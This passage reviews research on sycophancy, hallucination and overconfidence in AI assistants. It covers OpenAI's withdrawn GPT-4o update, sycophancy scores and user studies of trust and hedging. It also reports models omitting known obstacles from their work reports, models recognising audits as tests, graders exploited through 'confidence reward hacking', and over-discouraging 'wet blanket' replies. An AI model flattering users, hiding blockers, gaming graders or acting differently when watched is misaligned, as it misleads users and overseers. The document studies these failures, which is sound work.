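OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination (stating invented facts), deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try new versions early, and announce small updates with their known limitations. In the shorter account, it also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate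 click, but it still depends on users discovering their assistant's mistakes. For example, someone who follows bad advice about a phone battery may never connect it with the battery failing early.

### When users lost GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Many users complained that the new model was cold and terse, and some described GPT-4o as a lost friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. About a week after the launch, it announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal. It also said that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

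The reaction to the loss of GPT-4o in August is weak evidence that people want a sycophantic assistant. The version users lost was not the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. They may have missed its warmth, and a warm answer can still correct a mistake. They had also lost the ability to choose which model answered them, and people who complain in public are not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. The episode is better evidence of commercial pressure, because OpenAI had apologised for an overly agreeable model in spring and was making its successor warmer by late summer.

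OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Free users could not choose it, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred the older model.

Users have continued to complain about the manner of much stronger models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the statement in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and judges that most user feedback on Astra was negative, largely because the model is bad at working out what people want. An assistant can become more pleasant without becoming sycophantic, but if OpenAI measures pleasantness by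 users' immediate reactions, it will face the same difficulty as in April 2025.

### Sycophancy scores

GPT-5, which many people found cold, was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own offline test, which used stored prompts rather than live users. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a third-party list of results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5 (64% lower) and 4 for its reasoning version (72% lower). Lower scores mean less sycophancy.

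The improvement was partly deliberate. In training GPT-5, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward. This shows that a developer can train against sycophancy, but it also makes the test less independent, since a model trained with one sycophancy grader should score well with a similar one.

A system card is the report on safety and behaviour that a developer publishes with a model. The safety and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for hallucinations and for deceptive interactions with users, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy under another heading, but without a score on the test used for GPT-4o and GPT-5, readers cannot tell whether the progress between those two models has continued.

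Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025, scored 70 to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user in long conversations and another grades the replies. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes both hallucination and sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but adds a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, a name that suggests needless discouragement. A sycophancy test that contains only bad ideas can reward this fault, because a model that discourages every idea will pass. A fair test also needs users who are right and plans that deserve support.

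These figures cannot be used to rank companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different prompts, definitions and graders. A percentage fall also does not show a model's final rate. An 80% fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found clear signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a sycophancy test might correct the user during the test but give way to users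 in ordinary conversations, or it might behave the same in both. Until developers measure the difference, low sycophancy scores are stronger evidence of how models behave in tests than of how they behave in ordinary conversations.

### Reports that leave out the difficulties

Assistants now carry out long tasks and report on their work, which gives them new ways to mislead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

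OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports in its summary that the new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The card discusses this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception", and an October 2026 update on two smaller models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has a section with the same title. "Known" means that the models were not simply unaware of the obstacles. A report that doesn't mention a missing file reads better than an honest one, and a rater who saw only the report would probably prefer it. But an automatic reward for finishing tasks could teach the same habit without any rater. AI graders are a third possible source. Mowshowitz's impression from use is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

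Claude Mythos 5.2 shows a related weakness in judging its own ideas. For its system card, Anthropic had teams use the model on difficult scientific tasks, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In a second scenario, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Anthropic nevertheless found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it tended to overrate small variations on existing work. The participants had good reason to value the model, since graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. But their satisfaction did not reflect this fault, which takes a specialist to notice.

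### Guessing when the model does not know

Outside testers have better data on overconfident guessing than on sycophancy, because factual questions have answers that anyone can check. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which models can answer difficult factual questions or decline. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

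The differences between leading models are very large. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the firm recorded the others in late October:

| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
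| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. The second guesses on 4%, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38. Of the answers each model gives, 28% are wrong for the first and about 3% for the second. Users may not be able to tell from the wording which answers are guesses.

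More accurate models do not necessarily guess less when they don't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 67% of questions answered correctly and an overall score of 43. That score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 24% of its answers were wrong. This means it guessed, rather than declined, on about 73% of the questions it did not get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guess rate on the same leaderboard, at 1%. A model can reach a low rate by declining almost every question, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

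Comparisons over time are less reliable because the test has changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version that drops questions that had become too easy or were public, adds others and corrects ambiguous ones. Still, top scores have risen a lot since the test began. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only 4 of 40 models had given more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, despite a high rate of guessing. By autumn 2026, the leader was GPT-6 Astra, with 44. On an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from between those dates, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of guessing, at 17%.

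Developers' own hallucination figures measure something different from the outside test and can change quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch-day announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed that to 2% and lowered the rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. The 2% rate does not contradict the 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, because the outside test uses hard questions and counts only those that the model failed.

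Rater preferences are one possible cause of guessing, since people tend to mark down expressions of doubt, but ordinary accuracy tests encourage it too. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that when a test rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones, models and the companies training them have an incentive to attempt every question. On such a test, a model with a 20% chance of guessing right scores an expected 0.2 points for guessing and nothing for declining. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a developer trains a model with scoring that does not penalise wrong answers, the model can learn to guess even if no human rater has compared its answers.

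Results from deployed assistants cannot separate these causes, because developers mix many rewards and publish few details of their training. The system prompt also affects behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt reduced the harm before the company restored the older model. Outsiders would need at least the rate of guessing just before and just after preference-based training to isolate its effect.

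The gap between 4% and 59% shows that assistants built with current methods don't have to bluff when they lack an answer. Google's low figures come from large commercial models that compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures don't measure the drawback of caution, which is how many questions Gemini 4 Argon declined but could have answered.

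## User studies of trust, reliance and expectations

Tests such as AA-Omniscience count an assistant's guesses, but a guess does harm only if somebody acts on it. User studies measure whether people believe an answer, whether they like the assistant that gave it, and whether they come to expect the same behaviour from future assistants. These are separate outcomes. Someone who asks how to drain a phone battery might dislike a blunt correction but still follow it, or enjoy an agreeable answer but still check it against the manual. Neither reaction shows what that person will expect from the next assistant.

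### Believing the answer

The wording of an answer gives users little help in spotting errors. In tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance).

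Zhou and colleagues, who counted hedges in rating data, also ran a trivia game to see how people respond to them. An imaginary assistant called Marvin answered questions about capital cities that few players would know. In the simplest version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time after a strengthener like this or a plain statement, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge.

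An assistant therefore doesn't have to claim certainty to be believed. If training removes hedges and leaves plain statements, as the OpenAssistant reward model would encourage, users will probably rely on more answers even if strengtheners don't become more common.

In three longer versions, new groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds, saw complete answers and learned after each decision whether it had been right. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

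When Marvin always put strengtheners on right answers and hedges on wrong ones, players made the right decision 97% of the time. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version put strengtheners on five wrong answers, and the underconfident version put hedges on five right ones. Marvin's wording was reliable in the remaining 30 rounds of both versions.

| Version | Right decisions, rounds 1–20 | Right decisions, rounds 21–50 |
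|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered fully from the underconfident Marvin but not from the overconfident one. Over the last 30 rounds, they made about four mistakes each in the overconfident version and fewer than one in the underconfident version. Early overconfidence also made hedges less effective. Every hedged answer was wrong, but players relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the simplest version of the game.

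Zhou and colleagues say players relied too much on the overconfident answers in the early rounds, because they relied on 81% of strengtheners when only 66% of those answers were right. But under the game's scoring, a player who knew nothing about the capitals did best by relying on every strengthener, which earned an average of 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points per answer, while looking the answer up earned nothing. The lasting effect is better evidence of harm, although some of it may be sensible caution, since nobody told the players that Marvin had improved. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones. Real users rarely find out at once whether an answer was right, so they may take longer to notice overconfidence.

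In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

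The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations had an AUC of about 0.6, so the explanations evidently left out information that the models had.

People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. Part of this overestimation may have arisen because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 therefore got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, so participants who assumed a more typical level of accuracy would have overestimated both models. The choice of questions explains the calibration error better than it explains why people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

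In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence followed the wording, as it had in the trivia game. It also rose with length, from bare statements of about nine words, to short explanations of 24 to 34 words, to long ones with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The extra text did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

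Length may therefore make an answer more believable without making people prefer it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested controlled rewrites, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. The two studies used different tasks, but they are a reason not to use people's preference for an answer as a measure of whether they believe it.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They analyzed only the trials in which the two happened to match, such as those where "I am not sure" had appeared with a low-confidence answer. In these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

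The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An honest warning helps only if the user can find a better answer, and these participants knew little about the subjects. A person with a phone manual or a search engine might benefit more.

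Inaccurate hedges may also do little good. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed exactly on an AI partner's wrong turns with hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty. The perfectly placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong turns from 59% to 34% and hardly changed acceptance of correct turns. The model's own hedges fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the wrong turns they flagged and by about 18 on correct turns, but neither change was statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out an effect. Still, the findings suggest that training a model to hedge more often, without making it better at recognising its mistakes, could reduce reliance on right answers as much as on wrong ones.

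### Liking an assistant that agrees

Many personal questions have no answer that a user can check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied whether assistants endorse what users have done or plan to do, and how this affects users. This kind of sycophancy is broader than agreement with a false belief.

The researchers compared 11 models with human advisers and reported in their summary that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models did so in about 87%, which is a difference of 48 points but a relative increase of about 124%.

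Most replies took no clear position, and the researchers left these out. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the number of replies of each kind. Putting the excluded replies back gives a different picture:

| Reply to a request for advice | 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorses the action | 25% | 12% |
| Explicitly does not endorse it | 3% | 19% |
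| Neutral, or endorses it only by implication | 72% | 68% |

The models explicitly endorsed the action about twice as often as people did. The two groups differed more in open disapproval, which was common among people and rare among the models. The human replies came from newspaper advice columnists and popular comments on Reddit, where bluntness may win votes, so they are not a standard of good advice.

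The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Because of this selection, the human rate of siding with the poster is zero by design and any disagreement with the community counts as sycophancy, so a model that disagreed at random would also have scored above zero. When users described deception, illegal acts or other harmful behaviour, the models endorsed it in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

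These tests date from March to August 2025 and included GPT-5, which was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own test. On the requests for advice, however, both models endorsed the user's action in about 91% of the replies that took a clear position. A developer can evidently reduce sycophancy on one measure and leave it almost unchanged on another.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to measure the effect on users. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o. The table gives the differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic conditions on seven-point scales. "Willingness to repair" combines apologising, improving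 the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when participants discussed their own conflicts, but all were statistically significant. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other condition. Neither a warmer tone nor the label on the reply significantly changed these judgements. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

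Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher, reported roughly 6 to 9% more trust, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. The study did not track whether they actually returned.

The comparison condition makes these results hard to interpret. In the live conversations, the researchers told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had also chosen ambiguous conflicts, in which either person might have a reasonable case. Some participants therefore received criticism they didn't deserve, and their lower ratings may have been fair. Without a neutral condition, we can't tell how much of the difference came from support making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The difference in quality ratings was also only about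 half a point on the seven-point scale, which is small given that one assistant defended the user and the other condemned them.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. When participants were then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

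People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A large minority, 45.4%, preferred an assistant that did not simply agree. The sycophantic version may also have benefited from how the researchers made the neutral one. They passed its replies through a second model that removed affirming language, which could have made the neutral version sound colder than an ordinary balanced adviser.

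Flattery can influence even people who want objective advice if they can't recognise it as flattery. In the preprint, 7% of participants who had talked to the sycophantic model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the model that condemned them. The difference was not significant.

### Hedges, refusals and questions

According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges in search answers, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users' own answers more accurate. The hedges also made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. Lower confidence is the intended effect when an answer is doubtful, but training on users' confidence in the assistant would have penalized this wording even though it helped users.

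Outright refusals are even less popular. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users' average satisfaction with infrequent refusals was 1.23 when the assistant gave no explanation and 1.91 when it did. Explanations did not help when refusals were frequent. Seeing refusals did not significantly change users' satisfaction with the other answers, whether correct or invented. Average satisfaction was slightly lower for an assistant that occasionally declined than for one that never did.

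Clarifying questions, by contrast, increased satisfaction. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before recommending a plan. The researchers had selected these questions for their usefulness, and each one offered two options and explained their drawbacks. Participants who answered them were more satisfied with the assistant and felt it understood them better, but their general trust in it did not change.

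The questions also made people less careful. Two of the three plans each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, a user might need a lock fitted within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then give a plan that matched their answer but had a two-week delivery time.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
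| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The rise in acceptance of correct plans may be a real benefit, because those plans reflected the preferences people had just given, while the assistant that asked nothing had to pick options at random. The rise for flawed plans is over-reliance, and it came mainly from plans with errors in the parts the questions had covered. People accepted 60% of those plans, compared with 43% of plans with errors elsewhere. Being asked about the installation seems to have made people assume the assistant had dealt with every aspect of it.

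These results appear to conflict with the rating data that Shaikh and colleagues examined, where rejected answers contained questions more often than preferred ones. But Shaikh and colleagues also suggested that judging one response at a time hides the benefit of a question, and the results fit this suggestion because Zheng's participants judged the assistant after receiving a plan based on their replies. The dislike of questions in rating data may therefore come from the comparison format rather than from users.

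The number of questions an agent asks probably matters too. *Why Bother Me Again?* summarises an experiment in which an AI agent posted messages in a group chat for its user. People trusted the agent more when it asked for approval only for messages flagged as sensitive than when it asked about every message. In another experiment, having to approve each of an agent's actions made the work feel like more effort and did not raise trust.

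### Three weeks of use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show whether people's expectations change. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer one with 1,364 people between January and April 2026. Over three weeks, participants either had 12 conversations about personal matters with the sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or did not use an AI as part of the study. The suggested topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

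People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported being slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. Intellectual humility did not differ between the two groups.

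A separate experiment with 592 people tested expectations after a single conversation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel that they had already discussed it enough.

These are expectations of other people, and neither experiment measured what participants expected from other AI systems. The three-week results give only limited support to the idea that people come to want more agreement over time. Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, and the increase was steeper than for the neutral one. But their mood after conversations and their certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. The sycophantic assistant scored higher on several of these measures from the beginning, which suggests an immediate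 preference more than one acquired through use.

### The feedback argument

Cheng and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which users prefer sycophantic assistants and developers train on that preference. A stronger version of the argument adds that using such assistants changes what people prefer. It has four premises:

1. Current assistants usually give immediate, confident and agreeable answers.
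2. People who use them come to expect such answers from any assistant.
3. Because of this expectation, they give lower ratings to hedges, questions and disagreement.
4. Developers train the next model on these ratings, which makes it more confident and agreeable still.

Researchers have tested the first premise, and it is broadly true, with large exceptions. Most wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* contained no hedge, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested seldom openly disapproved of users' actions. But some assistants, such as Gemini 4 Argon, rarely guess when they lack an answer, so users of different assistants may learn to expect different things.

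The second premise is an inference. The trivia game shows that people form lasting impressions of one assistant from a few early answers, but nobody switched the players to a different assistant to see whether those impressions carried over. Players also learned to judge when to rely on the assistant from how confident it sounded. When Marvin was calibrated, they relied on hedged answers 7% of the time in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds, while their reliance on answers with strengtheners rose from 94% to 99%. If experience shapes expectations, an honest assistant could teach people to value hedges.

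The third premise combines an observation about users' reactions with an explanation of them. Studies have measured low satisfaction with refusals, reduced confidence in hedged answers and a preference for support over criticism. Clarifying questions, however, raised satisfaction when users saw the result. No study has shown that earlier use of AI causes any of these reactions. People liked agreement long before chatbots existed, and a hedged answer is usually less useful than an equally accurate confident one. The protests when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o fit the premise but had other possible causes.

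Some experiments directly support part of the fourth premise by showing that training on satisfaction or approval can make models more misleading. OpenAI also suspects that users' ratings contributed to its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on user satisfaction has probably already increased sycophancy, but they did not measure this. Users' ratings alone do not determine the next model, because developers can also add rewards that discourage sycophancy, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

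The loop depends on the second and third premises, because the effect of a fixed bias among users need not grow. In the earlier hedging example, a 62% preference for unhedged answers reduced hedging from 40% to 20% at β = 2. If the developer builds the next model from another starting model that hedges 40% of the time, and users' preferences have not changed, hedging falls to 20% again. If users have become accustomed to the first model and now prefer unhedged answers 70% of the time, hedging falls to 11%.

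However, a decline in hedging from one model to the next would not prove that users' expectations had changed. A developer might train the second starting model on the first finished model's answers, so that it hedges only 20% of the time before any ratings. The original 62% preference would then reduce hedging to about 9%.

A direct test would have people who had used different assistants rate the same new answers. Ibrahim and colleagues have already randomly assigned people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant for three weeks. At the end of such a study, researchers could show every group the same pairs of answers from an unfamiliar assistant, such as a confident answer and an equally accurate hedged one, or an answer that agrees with the user and one that politely corrects them. If the sycophantic group rated the hedged and correcting answers lower than the other groups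 did, that would be evidence for the second and third premises. Repeating the ratings a few months later would show whether the effect lasts long enough to influence the training of another model.

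## Trials of training that rewards honest confidence

Overconfident answers can also arise without human raters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models guess because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know". When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. AA-Omniscience counters the incentive to guess by deducting a point for each wrong answer.

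### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, in which a language model grades replies to users, gave partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores encourage guessing even when they are not used as the training reward. The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which declined more often and made far fewer errors.

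Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The preprint lists the second penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

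The *Nature* paper tested this scoring on four 2025 models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. But with a stated penalty of 1 point, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

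Explaining the scoring penalty in the prompt helped even without the safeguard. With a 1-point penalty, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by declining every question.

Accuracy tests and biased raters reward different things. An accuracy test gives the same score to "I think it's Canberra" and "It's certainly Canberra", so it discourages declining to answer but not hedging. It gives no points for agreeing with a false belief, so rewarding accuracy cannot explain sycophancy. Raters react to wording, but those who notice mistakes can also discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

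The two causes can also combine. Suppose a developer adopts the 75% threshold, which deducts 3 points for a mistake, but adds a rater signal that deducts 1 point for "I don't know" and 0.5 for a hedge. If p is the probability of being correct, a plain answer earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, and declining earns −1. Answering now scores better than declining whenever p is above 50%, instead of 75%, and leaving out the hedge always raises the score. Changing only the tests or only the raters' instructions would therefore not fix both the guessing and the wording.

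A model can make things up without either cause. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the pretraining text, a well-calibrated pretrained model will invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

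### Proper scoring

Declining conveys little information, because a user cannot tell whether an answer that the model does give has a 76% or a 99% chance of being right. A model can instead state a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the developer can reward it as follows:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy from 1950. Averaged over answers that have a probability p of being right, the reward is

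2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

A model that is right 60% of the time therefore receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.32 if it states 80% and 0.20 if it states 100%. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score. The best average reward is p², where p is the probability that the answer is right, so the model also gets more reward by choosing answers that are more likely to be right. If the developer rewards only correctness, the average reward is p whatever confidence the model states. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward does not discourage confident errors.

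Rewarding calibration alone can encourage deliberate mistakes. Without the correctness term, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this "confidence reward hacking" and derive the conditions that prevent it in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. The combined reward above is safe, but if the weight on the Brier term is doubled, deliberate mistakes score higher whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is unsafe even with a point for correctness, because deliberate mistakes then score higher whenever that chance is below about 65%. In experiments on reading and mathematics questions, Tan and colleagues found that models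 could learn to hack the unsafe rewards on some questions but resisted doing so under the safe ones.

They also show that proper scoring is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a model takes the same quiz at every threshold t from 0 to 100% and answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. If the developer weights the points at each threshold by 2(1 − t) and adds them up, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one loses q², which is the same as the reward above.

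### Recalibrating the reward model

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favour high confidence scores, tried two ways of correcting this within RLHF. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model. The researchers took ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. The loss is

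loss = −log σ( R[chosen, high] − R[chosen, low] ) − log σ( R[rejected, low] − R[rejected, high] )

where R is the reward. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) from the answer, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares r with m, a running average of recent rewards:

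adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

If the running average is 0.4, an answer with a reward of 1.0 earns 1.48 when the model stated 90% confidence and 0.64 when it stated 20%. An answer with a reward of −0.2 earns −0.68 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 20%.

The table shows accuracy and calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning:

| Questions | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
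|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 76.4%, 0.173 | 77.1%, 0.121 | 77.0%, 0.046 |
| Science (SciQ) | 91.1%, 0.068 | 89.8%, 0.027 | 90.6%, 0.032 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.5%, 0.425 | 47.0%, 0.399 | 44.6%, 0.349 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 50.5%, 0.408 | 50.2%, 0.385 | 48.0%, 0.332 |

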